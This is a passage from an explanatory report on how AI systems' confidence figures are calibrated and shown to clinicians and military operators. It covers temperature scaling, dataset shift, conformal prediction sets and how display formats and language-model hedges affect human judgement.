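With logits of 3 and 1, a temperature of 1 leaves the confidence unchanged at 88%. A temperature of 2 reduces the logits to 1.5 and 0.5, and the confidence falls to 73%. A temperature of 0.5 raises them to 6 and 2, and the confidence rises to 98%. Temperatures above 1 therefore correct overconfidence, while those below 1 correct underconfidence.

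Developers try different values of T on labelled cases kept out of the training data, and keep the one that gives the true answers the highest probability overall. The method takes little computation, and a hospital can add it to an existing system if it has access to the logits. Conformal prediction also uses held-out cases, but to build lists of possible answers.

For the 1,000 X-rays, with two possible answers each, a temperature of 1.34 would lower confidence figures of 95% to 90%, 80% to 74% and 60% to 57.5%. The ECE would fall from 0.049 to about 0.01. The correction would make the 60% figure, which was right to begin with, slightly less accurate, because a single temperature can't fix different errors at different levels of confidence.

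Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant, which leaves their order unchanged, so the system gives the same answers and makes the same mistakes. When there are only two possible answers, the cases also stay in the same order of confidence, so temperature scaling can make the confidence figures more accurate on average but can't make them any better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

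### A calibrated figure can still be useless

A program that displayed "7% chance of collapsed lung" for every patient in the Mardin study would be almost perfectly calibrated, because about 7% of them had one. But it would be no help in identifying those patients, because everyone would get the same figure, and its AUROC would be 0.5.

GPT-5.6-sol has a milder form of this problem. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, nearly all its answers had a stated confidence between 90% and 100%. A developer could correct the overconfidence by displaying 82% instead of 98%, but the operator would then see 82% on nearly every answer and still not know which ones to check.

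Overconfidence is easier to correct when the confidence figures still rank problems usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 87 open conjectures in geometry and asked how likely it was to resolve each. Its probabilities were far too high, but they tended to be higher for the problems it went on to solve. With enough past results, a developer could lower the probabilities while keeping their order.

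A report on a confidence figure should give both its calibration and its discrimination. The Brier score reflects both in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. On a four-choice test, a program that guesses at random and always states 25% has a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875.

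Some well-known models do worse than that. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private questions, and five had a Brier score above 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, although it was newer than several models that beat it. The questions were deliberately odd (some asked for a particular word in a novel), so the ranking may not hold for medicine.

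### Good averages can hide a badly served group

Suppose a system gives 80% confidence to each of 1,000 X-rays and is right on 800 of them, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated overall. Of the 1,000 X-rays, 800 come from fixed machines, and the system is right on 680 of those (85%). The other 200 come from portable machines, and it is right on only 120 of those (60%). A doctor on a ward that uses portable machines will therefore see 80% confidence on X-rays that the system gets right only 60% of the time.

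Language models' calibration on medical questions appears to vary by specialty. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 100 questions from each of 20 specialties. The average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. With only 100 questions per specialty, chance accounts for part of each ECE, and the questions may have differed in difficulty. Still, a hospital's public health team would have good reason not to rely on an ECE pooled across specialties.

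Multicalibration is a method for calibrating a system within many groups at once, including groups that overlap, such as women, people over 70 and patients whose X-rays came from a portable machine. It works roughly as follows:

1. The developer lists the groups and divides the confidence scale into levels.
2. An algorithm compares confidence with accuracy for each group at each level.
3. Where it finds a gap larger than the developer will tolerate, it moves the predictions for that group at that level towards the observed rate.
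4. It checks all the groups again, because a correction for women also changes the figures for women over 70, and stops when no large gap remains.

The main obstacle is the amount of labelled data required. Ten groups and ten confidence levels make 100 combinations, and measuring the accuracy of just one to within 3 or 4 points takes about 200 labelled cases if that accuracy is 60%. Hullman and colleagues consider the method impractical in many common situations, especially when a model has many possible answers. The method also can't protect groups that nobody thought to list or that can't be identified from the hospital's records. A hospital with less data can still check the few groups it is most concerned about and warn staff where the figure is unreliable.

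### When the cases change

All these checks depend on future cases resembling the ones in the test. When the cases change, which is called dataset shift, the system may show no sign that anything is wrong.

*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (Zhang, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes two networks trained to detect collapsed lungs and fluid around the lungs, using about 191,000 chest X-rays from a Stanford dataset. Both did worse on X-rays from another hospital system. For collapsed lung, one network's AUROC, a measure of how well it separates sick from healthy patients, fell from 0.935 to 0.810, and the other's fell from 0.914 to 0.836. The networks' ranking reversed, but the Stanford test had only 202 images, too few to rank them reliably.

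Temperature scaling did not help. The temperatures that best fitted the Stanford images were all below 1, which raises confidence on every answer, right or wrong. At the other hospital system, the ECE hardly changed, but average confidence on wrong answers rose for both networks and both conditions, for example from 72% to 76% for one network on fluid. Part of that rise follows directly from the lower temperature, but doctors there would still have seen higher confidence on wrong answers without better calibration.

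One network may have learned where collapsed lungs tended to occur rather than what they look like. Zhang and colleagues made heat maps of the image areas that most affected its answers. The maps centred on the upper right lung in 15 of its 18 most confident correct detections of a collapsed lung and in all eight of its most confident false alarms. The researchers suggest that the network learned this pattern because many collapses in the Stanford data followed the insertion of a catheter on the right side.

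The calibration method that works best at one hospital may not work best at the next. *MVC-Bench* (2026) ranked seven methods on eight models that combine images and text. For most models on photographs of the retina, the ranking on familiar data either did not predict the ranking on data from elsewhere or was closer to its reverse. The new hospital therefore needs to label some of its own cases and test the methods on those.

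Military target recognition has the same problem, and it can be worse because radar sensors differ so much. Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, tested six models on radar images of cargo ships, tankers and fishing boats. After training on images with a resolution of about 20 metres, one model was right 64.5% of the time on images with a resolution of about 1.5 metres, which was the same as the share of cargo ships in the test. It labelled nearly everything "cargo" and recognised no tankers or fishing boats.

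They then left one type of ship out of the training data and checked whether each uncertainty score was higher for the unknown ships. An AUROC of 50% means that a score is no better than chance:

| Ship type left out, and dataset | Softmax | Dropout | Distance from nearest known type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanker, 1.5-metre images | 42.5% | 50.2% | 87.9% |
| Fishing boat, 20-metre images | 75.0% | 52.0% | 82.9% |
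| Tanker, 20-metre images | 58.4% | 51.5% | 48.0% |

These are the best results from any of the six models. In the 1.5-metre images, softmax confidence was typically higher for tankers, which were not in the model's training data, than for the types of ship it was trained on. Distance worked very well on those images but failed on tankers in the 20-metre images. It was also poor at catching mistakes on types of ship that were in the training data, so a designer would need another score for those. Dropout was close to useless throughout, but Awais and colleagues applied it only to a small final part of each model, so it may do better if applied to the whole network.

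A score that detects one kind of shift may miss another. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) trained models on chemical measurements of white wines and tested whether their uncertainty rose on reds. Many models separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of up to 0.98, because red wines generally differ greatly from whites in these measurements. When the test included only reds as close to the training data as the whites, the best AUROC was 0.67, from an ensemble, and several models that had scored highest on the full set were close to chance. Similarly, a detector that flags X-rays from an unfamiliar machine may fail on a new disease that produces ordinary-looking images. Developers should test a detector on the changes they expect and not assume it will catch others.

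### Can a system tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart?

A blurred image (aleatoric uncertainty) and a clear but unfamiliar one (epistemic uncertainty) call for different responses, but researchers disagree about whether software can reliably show the operator which is the problem.

A common method for separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty uses an ensemble of networks and entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question, entropy is 1 bit when the probability is 50% and 0 when it is 0% or 100%. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the networks' average prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty is the average of the entropies of their separate predictions. Epistemic uncertainty is total uncertainty minus aleatoric uncertainty.

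Suppose four networks each give the same X-ray a 50% chance of showing a collapsed lung. Total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric, because every network's prediction is equally ambiguous. On another film, two networks give 100% and two give 0%. The average is again 50%, but the individual predictions contain no uncertainty, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that this split breaks down even in theory. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement, it is at its maximum for the film that the networks disagree about. But some researchers define it by how many explanations still fit the data, and they would call it close to zero here because only two remain, "certainly collapsed" and "certainly normal". The paper also cites tests on real images in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations of 0.8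 to 0.999, where 1 means that they put the images in the same order. The aleatoric estimates were about as good as the epistemic ones at spotting unfamiliar images, which suggests that both were measuring much the same thing.

Ensembles can also miss errors that all their networks share. If every network fits a straight line to a curved relationship, the networks will agree, and their errors will look like noise in the data. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that such bias makes standard methods overstate aleatoric uncertainty and understate epistemic uncertainty. Displaying these estimates is dangerous because a doctor may blame the patient's film for uncertainty that comes from the model.

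De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) reply in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* that correlated estimates don't prove a method has failed to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. If rare conditions also tend to produce unclear images, both kinds are high together, and accurate estimates should be correlated too. A fairer test is to change one kind and see whether the estimate of the other stays the same. They varied the amount of training data, which should affect only epistemic uncertainty, and shuffled some of the labels, which should affect mainly aleatoric uncertainty. An ensemble trained on a large set of everyday photographs gave good estimates of epistemic uncertainty, but its aleatoric estimates also changed with the amount of data.

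Wizgall and colleagues generated the outcomes in their data themselves, so they could compare estimates of uncertainty with the true values. The true values of the two kinds of uncertainty were correlated, at 0.42 on average by one common definition of epistemic uncertainty, which supports de Jong and colleagues. The best of 17 methods ranked cases fairly well on both kinds. The worst method's estimates had a correlation of only 0.16 with the true epistemic uncertainty. Another problem was that one method put cases in virtually the same order for both kinds, so its second figure added almost no information. These tests used tables of numbers rather than images, so they don't show how well the methods would work on X-rays.

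Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty may be harder to separate in a pretrained model. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports that the epistemic estimate had a correlation of 0.985 with true aleatoric uncertainty in a pretrained model, compared with 0.312 in one trained from scratch. Many developers of medical software start from pretrained models because they have few images of their own.

A system can therefore separate uncertainty that comes from the model from uncertainty that comes from the image in favourable conditions, but a developer has to demonstrate this for each system. The evidence is stronger for estimates of model, or epistemic, uncertainty. A display can use one to warn that an image is unlike the training data if the estimate has passed tests on the relevant kinds of change. There is much less support for a message such as "this uncertainty comes from the image, not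 the model". Measuring blur directly is safer than relying on such a message to detect it.

### What the figure leaves out

A model's confidence depends on its data, its list of answers and its question. It can be well calibrated on tests and still miss problems with any of these:

- The record may be out of date, as it reportedly was at Minab. A model can be 99% sure that a building matches its entry in a database, and be right, when the entry itself is years old.
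- The labels may be wrong. Software assigned the labels that Zhang and colleagues used to test their networks at the other hospital system, and during training they counted findings marked "uncertain" as present. If the training and test labels contain the same mistakes, a calibration check will not reveal them. An accuracy of 87% then means that the model agreed with the labels 87% of the time.
- The true answer may not be on the list. Softmax divides 100% among the answers available, so a model that knows only cargo ships and fishing boats will label a tanker as one or the other, perhaps with high confidence.
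- The question may be badly posed. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that people often leave out information or haven't settled what they want to know. If a doctor asks whether a drug is safe without mentioning that the patient is pregnant, a high probability for "yes" may answer the wrong question.
- Someone may have tampered with the input. Mobility Engineering Tech's *AI Research Strengthens Certainty in Battlefield Decision-Making* describes US Army research on battlefield networks in which an enemy has infiltrated sensors and made them supply false data.
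- The answer may not settle the decision. A correct label of "missile launcher" does not tell a commander how many civilians are standing beside it.

People have to check for these problems by other means. A display can help by showing the date of the record and the answers the model could choose from, neither of which requires estimating a probability.

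## Choosing what to report: one probability, a range or a set of possible answers

Suppose a model examines a photograph of a skin lesion and assigns a probability of 0.60 to a mole, 0.25 to melanoma, 0.10 to keratosis (here, a harmless scaly growth) and 0.05 to anything else. A designer could show the doctor the top answer and its probability, all four probabilities, or a prediction set, which lists the plausible diagnoses. If the model estimated a quantity, such as how many days a patient will stay in hospital, the designer could show an interval around the estimate.

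| Form | Example | What the operator learns | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top answer | "Mole, 60%" | How likely the leading answer is | What makes up the other 40% |
| Probabilities for all answers | "Mole 60%, melanoma 25%, keratosis 10%, other 5%" | How likely each answer is | Whether each figure is calibrated |
| Interval around a quantity | "3 to 7 days in hospital" | A range of plausible values | Which values in the range are likelier |
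| Prediction set | "Mole or melanoma" | Which answers remain plausible at a chosen error rate | Which of them is likelier, and how unlikely the others are |

The full list of probabilities contains the most information. A doctor can work out the prediction set from the list but can't work out the probabilities from a set such as "mole or melanoma". A doctor who refers every patient with at least a 4.8% chance of melanoma would refer this patient, because the list puts the chance at 25%.

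A list of probabilities for 1,000 possible answers is too long to be practical for a reader, and it misleads if the model isn't calibrated for every answer. Hullman and colleagues note that the data needed for this calibration grow exponentially with the number of answers. A set of possible answers, called a prediction set, can be much shorter. A method called conformal prediction can ensure that the set contains the true answer in a chosen proportion of cases, even when the model's probabilities are wrong.

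### How conformal prediction builds a set

The most common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. The developer sets aside labelled cases that the model did not train on, in this example 99 lesions with confirmed diagnoses.
2. For each lesion, the developer subtracts the model's probability for the true diagnosis from 1. A melanoma to which the model gave 0.25 scores 0.75, so a high score means that the model gave the truth little chance.
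3. The developer chooses an error rate, here 10%.
4. The developer sorts the scores and takes the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − error rate), rounded up, where n is the number of cases. Here that is 100 × 0.9, so the developer takes the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.85.
5. For each new lesion, the software keeps every diagnosis that would score 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15.

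The lesion in the example gets the set {mole, melanoma}, because 0.60 and 0.25 pass the cut-off while 0.10 and 0.05 do not.

If the new lesion comes from the same population as the other 99, the score of its true diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the true diagnosis. This holds even for a poor model, but a poor model gives true diagnoses higher scores, which raise the threshold and make the sets larger.

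The method needs at least nine cases for an error rate of 10% and at least 99 for an error rate of 1%. With only eight cases and a 10% error rate, step 4 needs the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the software has to list every diagnosis.

A set can also be empty. If the threshold were 0.40, a diagnosis would need a probability of at least 0.60, so a lesion whose top diagnosis had 0.55 would get none. A doctor might take a blank list to mean that nothing is wrong, so the screen should show a message that no diagnosis was probable enough to list.

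*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for quantities. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will stay 3 to 7 days. If the true value falls outside that range, the score is its distance from the nearer end. If it falls inside, the score is minus that distance. A stay of 9 days therefore scores 2, and a stay of 5 days scores −2. If the 90th smallest of 99 such scores is 1.5, the software widens every range by 1.5 days at each end, so 3 to 7 days becomes 1.5 to 8.5. If it is −0.5, the software narrows every range by half a day at each end.

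### What the guarantee does and does not promise

Coverage is the share of sets that contain the true answer. A guarantee of 90% coverage applies to the average over all cases, so the chance that a particular patient's set contains the right diagnosis may be higher or lower. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 lesions are easy to diagnose and 100 are hard. If the sets contain the true diagnosis for 846 of the easy lesions (94%) and 54 of the hard ones (54%), overall coverage is 90%, but the set for a hard lesion is only slightly more likely than not to include the right diagnosis.

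People easily mistake how often conformal sets contain the right answer on average for the probability that a particular set contains it. Hullman and colleagues point to published work that wrongly describes conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which the screen read "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of", followed by the set, although 92% was the average for all the sets. "Lists like this one contain the right answer in about 9 cases out of 10" would be no better for a hard case. An accurate message would have to refer to all the lists together.

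The 90% coverage guarantee is also an average over the different sets of calibration cases the developer might have collected. A hospital's long-run coverage will typically differ from 90% by about 3 percentage points if the developer used 99 cases, and by about 1 point with 999.

Finally, the guarantee fails if new cases don't resemble the calibration cases. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) built sets with 95% coverage on ordinary photographs. When they blurred the photographs or added artificial snow and frost, coverage tended to be around 80%, even though the sets grew much longer. Some versions of the method adjust the threshold after each case to track such changes, but this requires the true answer soon afterwards, which is seldom available in war.

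### What should an operator do with a set?

Hullman and colleagues argue that the best way to use a prediction set is not fully defined. A doctor with no other information can calculate the best action from a calibrated probability of melanoma and the harm from each mistake, but cannot do so with a prediction set instead of the probability. If the set includes every diagnosis above a 15% cut-off, a patient with an 80% chance of a mole and an 18% chance of melanoma gets the same set as a patient with those figures reversed. Both need a referral, but the second patient's is far more urgent.

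Doctors can also draw different conclusions from the same set. In an example from Hullman and colleagues, put in medical terms, doctors start with a probability of 1/2 for mole, 1/3 for keratosis and 1/6 for melanoma, then see the set {keratosis, melanoma} with 95% coverage. One doctor might divide the 95% between the two diagnoses in their original proportions, which gives melanoma about 32%. Another might ignore everything outside the set and treat the two as equally likely, which gives melanoma 50%. The correct figure depends on how often the model produces this set for patients with each condition, which the doctors don't know.

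Hullman and colleagues describe a 2025 proof by Kiyani and colleagues for a decision maker who knows only the set and its coverage, and who wants the smallest loss that can be guaranteed at that coverage rate. This person should find the worst result of each action among the answers in the set, then choose the action whose worst result is least bad. Suppose a needless referral counts as a loss of 1 and a missed melanoma as a loss of 20. If the set is {mole, melanoma}, the worst loss is 1 for a referral and 20 for sending the patient home, so the doctor refers. If the set is {mole, keratosis}, sending the patient home causes no loss in either case, so the doctor does that.

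This rule suits some medical work. Hullman and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians said they would use sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous, or to pick out patients who should stay in hospital. But how cautious the rule is depends on the error rate used to build the set. With a cut-off of 0.15, a patient with a 14% chance of melanoma gets a set without melanoma and goes home, although 14% is almost three times the referral threshold. If a stricter error rate moved the cut-off to 0.01, the doctor would refer a patient with a 2% chance, which is below the threshold. Referral then depends on the developer's choice of error rate rather than on a decision about harms.

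The rule is also less helpful when every action could be disastrous. A crew following it with the set {missile, airliner} would always make the same choice, however likely each answer was.

Treatment decisions are harder still because the outcome depends on the action. A patient might recover after surgery but not with a drug. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends the argument for acting on sets to these decisions by giving each action its own set of possible outcomes. A doctor could then compare the worst plausible result of surgery with that of the drug.

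### Do sets help people decide?

Cresswell and colleagues randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks: naming an object seen for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in a Reddit comment, or saying what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. The two kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, but the conformal sets were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers.

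People shown conformal sets were more accurate on all three tasks than people shown three answers, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. They also beat people with no help, but they weren't consistently faster. On the emotion task, people with sets were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people shown three answers and 67.2% for the model's top answer. The model's top answer also beat people with sets on the Wikipedia task.

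The sets helped most when they contained a single answer. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from seeing the model's answer when it was confident. Showing the top answer with its probability could also provide that information, but the experiment did not test such a display. For some objects that the model recognised poorly, such as batteries and blankets, people with sets tended to do worse than people with no help.

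Zhang and colleagues asked 600 people to label 16 photographs each, choosing from 1,000 labels. Twelve of the 16 photographs had artificial blur, snow or frost. A quarter of the participants had no help. The others saw the top answer with its probability, the top ten answers with their probabilities, or a conformal set without probabilities.

On altered photographs that were easy for the model, people with sets did worst of the three groups with help. They were right 79.5% of the time, compared with 85.7% for the top ten and 89.6% for the top answer. The results were different on altered photographs that were hard for the model:

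| Photographs | No help | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, with an average of 30 labels in the set | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Hard, with an average of 91 labels in the set | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |
| All photographs in the experiment | 41% | 63% | 64% | 66% |

The sets did better than the other displays on the hard photographs largely because they still contained the right label for 90% of them. The top ten contained it for 60% of the photographs in the first row and 20% of those in the second. But people did no better with a list of 91 labels than with no list. Long lists seem to have reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs too. On the unaltered photographs that were hard for the model, people were right 74.2% of the time with sets that averaged 8 labels and 52.8% with sets that averaged 51.5.

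The overall figures depend on the mix of photographs, which Zhang and colleagues chose to balance easy and hard cases. Showing the top answer might work better for a system that handles mostly easy cases. Participants were poor judges of the displays. They offered to pay about $1.70 to $1.84 to use their display again, whichever one they had, though no display had raised average earnings by more than $0.98.

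These participants were members of the public, and there is less evidence about clinicians. A 2021 study by Jain and colleagues tested a Google tool that gives doctors and nurses a list of possible skin conditions. The tool improved their diagnoses in one of every 8 to 10 cases, but this result doesn't show whether a conformal set would have done better than a list of fixed length.

### Should people have to choose from the set?

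Participants in both experiments could ignore the list. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested what happens when people can't in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people labelling noisy photographs of 16 kinds of animals and objects. Participants had to choose a label from the list under strict use, but could also click "Other" and choose any label under lenient use.

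Strict use, which limited people to the answers in the set, produced higher accuracy than lenient use at every error rate that gave good results. Without help, people were right 76.0% of the time, and the model alone was right 84.8% of the time. Under lenient use, people seldom gained much from being free to answer outside the set. They found the right answer outside a wrong set less often than they gave a wrong answer when the set contained the right one. Some of those wrong answers may have been other labels in the set, which strict use would not have prevented.

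Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also used people's answers to find the best error rate, instead of assuming 5% or 10%. Their 120 calibration images allowed 120 thresholds. They assumed that someone who picks the right label from a long list would also pick it from a shorter list that contains it. Each answer then gives information about many thresholds, so one pass through all 120 takes about seven answers instead of 120.

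Strict use is harder to justify in a clinic because a doctor often knows more than the model, whereas the participants saw only the photograph that the model saw. Strict use would stop a doctor from recording a diagnosis that the software had left out, even if the doctor was sure of it.

### When a set misleads someone who would have been right

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies this drawback of strict use. It defines counterfactual harm as a case in which a person who would have been right alone is wrong with the system.

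Suppose that a doctor working alone would correctly diagnose 760 of 1,000 lesions. The software's sets of possible diagnoses omit the true one for 100 lesions, including 40 that the doctor would have got right. If the doctor now gets those 40 wrong but the shorter lists help correct 80 other mistakes, accuracy rises from 76% to 80%, even though 40 patients are worse off because of the software.

A developer can limit this harm before anyone uses the system. The developer asks doctors to diagnose the calibration cases without help, then counts the cases in which the doctor was right and the set omitted the true diagnosis. If there are k such cases among n, the developer lengthens the sets until

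(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the chosen limit.

With 99 cases and a limit of 5%, k can be at most 4.

In tests on the noisy photographs, every threshold that left out any labels caused some harm. The threshold that gave the highest accuracy caused more harm than a 1% limit would allow. A hospital that wants to avoid causing new mistakes may therefore have to accept more mistakes overall.

The calculation relies on the same assumption about shorter lists, which nobody can check directly because a person can't see the same case for the first time both with and without help. A weaker assumption can be tested, but it often gives only a wide range for the harm. The method also counts every mistake equally, so omitting a melanoma counts the same as omitting a keratosis.

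In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people who saw the model's top answer did worse on the hard photographs than people without help, even though they were free to reject it.

### Rare conditions

Sets of possible diagnoses can meet their overall guarantee and still often omit a rare disease when the patient has it. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 lesions are melanomas. If the sets contain the true diagnosis for 890 of the other 980 lesions but only 10 of the melanomas, overall coverage is 90%, but coverage for melanoma is 50%.

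One remedy is to calculate a separate threshold for each disease, using only patients who have it. But rare diseases provide few calibration cases, and with an error rate of 10%, any disease with fewer than nine would appear on every list. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* that the lists become extremely large when many diseases have so few cases, and they propose two compromises.

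One way to choose the set of possible answers is to divide the system's probability for each answer by how common that answer is. If melanoma makes up 2% of lesions and keratosis 20%, a lesion with a 6% chance of melanoma and a 12% chance of keratosis scores 3 for melanoma and 0.6 for keratosis, so melanoma enters the set first. The developer then sets the threshold in the usual way, which preserves the guarantee on how often the set contains the right answer across all cases. A hospital can also give extra weight to the diseases it most wants to catch, but the method does not guarantee that rate for any particular disease.

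The other compromise uses a threshold between the overall one and the disease's own. If the overall threshold is 0.85 and melanoma's is 0.97, the halfway point is 0.91, so melanoma appears on the list when its probability is at least 9%, rather than 15% under the overall threshold or 3% under its own. In theory, overall coverage could fall from 90% to about 80%, but Ding and colleagues found that it stayed close to the target in practice. They tested both methods on photographs of plants and animals, so a hospital would need to check coverage for its own rare diseases.

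### Sets that people and software build together

Noorani and colleagues reverse the usual order: the expert proposes a set first, then the software removes unlikely answers and adds likely ones that the expert missed. It uses one probability cut-off for answers on the expert's list and another for the rest. Suppose a doctor proposes {mole, keratosis} for the lesion described earlier. If the software keeps the doctor's suggestions with a probability of at least 12% and adds other answers with a probability of at least 20%, it removes keratosis, adds melanoma and returns {mole, melanoma}.

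One cut-off guarantees that the software keeps the true diagnosis at a chosen rate when it is on the doctor's list, which limits counterfactual harm. The other guarantees that the software adds the true diagnosis at a chosen rate when the doctor has left it out. The developer calculates the cut-off for additions from past cases in which the doctor's list omitted the true diagnosis, and good doctors provide few of these. If a doctor omits it 3% of the time, it takes about 300 cases to collect the nine omissions needed to guarantee that the software adds the missing diagnosis 90% of the time.

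In tests on images, written medical cases and numerical predictions, Noorani and colleagues could make the joint sets shorter than those from the expert or the software alone, more likely to contain the truth, or both. They measured the quality of the sets, not the decisions people made with them. They expect experts to change their behaviour as they learn what the software catches, for example by proposing shorter lists, which would undermine the original calibration. Another version of their method updates the cut-offs once the true answer to each case is known.

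Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, use sets of possible answers to choose which members of a team should label an image. Their algorithm selects a group based on each expert's first answer and past mistakes, then has the group choose from the set, usually by majority vote. In simulations with recorded human answers, this did better than using random groups or the whole team. However, the algorithm excludes any expert whose first answer is outside the set, so a doctor who correctly identified a melanoma would have no vote if the model's set left melanoma out.

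## Choosing how to draw it: the main visual encodings and what they do to judgement

A forecast that a patient will spend 3 to 7 days in hospital can appear as a sentence, a bar, a strip that fades at both ends or a row of dots. People may make different decisions depending on which one they see, even if all four come from the same model. The encoding is the visual property that represents the uncertainty, such as length, position, colour or blur. A good encoding lets the operator quickly find the probability the decision depends on.

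Most experiments on encodings test members of the public on hypothetical tasks, such as catching a bus or running a power grid. Their results only partly carry over to professionals. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) describes earlier work in which experienced grid operators reacted to different drawings much as the public did, but tolerated far less risk overall. Experiments on the public can suggest which drawing is clearer, but they can't predict how often a doctor or a soldier will act on it.

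### Percentages and frequencies

A percentage takes up little room, and an operator can compare it directly with a decision threshold. A radiologist who recalls every woman with a cancer risk above 4.8% only needs to see "cancer: 6%".

Percentages are easy to misread when the reader doesn't know what they are percentages of. A doctor who sees "collapsed lung, 87%" could take it to mean that 87% of the lung has collapsed, that the software detects 87% of collapsed lungs, or that 87 of every 100 images with this score show one. Only the last is the system's confidence, so the screen or the training should explain this.

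Natural frequencies replace percentages with counts of people. Suppose 1% of women at a screening clinic have cancer, and the software flags 80% of the women who have it and 9.3% of those who don't. Few people can work out in their heads how likely a flagged woman is to have cancer, but counts make it easy. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and the software flags 8 of them. It also flags 92 of the 990 women without cancer, so 8 of the 100 flagged women have cancer.

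According to a table by Padilla, Kay and Hullman, reproduced in course slides by Koop (2021), people understand "1 out of 10" more intuitively than "10%". But Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, consider the evidence for frequencies like these inconclusive. They are probably most useful where a product's documentation gives only its detection and false alarm rates, or where a doctor has to explain a risk to a patient. If the screen already shows the 8%, nobody has to calculate it. A designer who uses frequencies should keep the total the same throughout, because "4 in 100" and "5 in 100" are easier to compare than "1 in 25" and "1 in 20".

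### Words such as "likely"

In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. People also read the same word differently in different contexts, as Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) note in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*.

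An organisation can assign fixed probability ranges to its words. US intelligence agencies now use a scale on which "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. But even a fixed scale can hide information the operator needs. A woman whose cancer is "very unlikely" on this scale has a risk of at least 5%, so the radiologist should recall her. Words work best alongside a number, or when the evidence is too weak to support one.

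### Hedges from a language model

Users of language models usually judge an answer by how it reads, without a percentage or a word from a fixed scale to guide them, and they do this badly. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested 301 people with answers from three older models. Participants read a question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

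The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. People who read the ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, they mostly erred by believing the models too often.

In a second experiment, the models' responses opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and the length of the explanation varied. For GPT-3.5, a long explanation typically had 115 words, while the shortest version had about nine and gave only the answer and the hedge. People were less confident in answers when the hedge expressed more doubt. But longer explanations made people more confident without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and the hedge.

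Steyvers and colleagues then selected the responses in which the hedge happened to match the model's internal confidence. With these responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more reliably, but their own answers to the questions were no more accurate. Most participants lacked the expertise to replace a doubtful answer with a better one, and when they overruled the model they were right only 33% of the time. Specialists might correct more of the model's errors when given the same warning.

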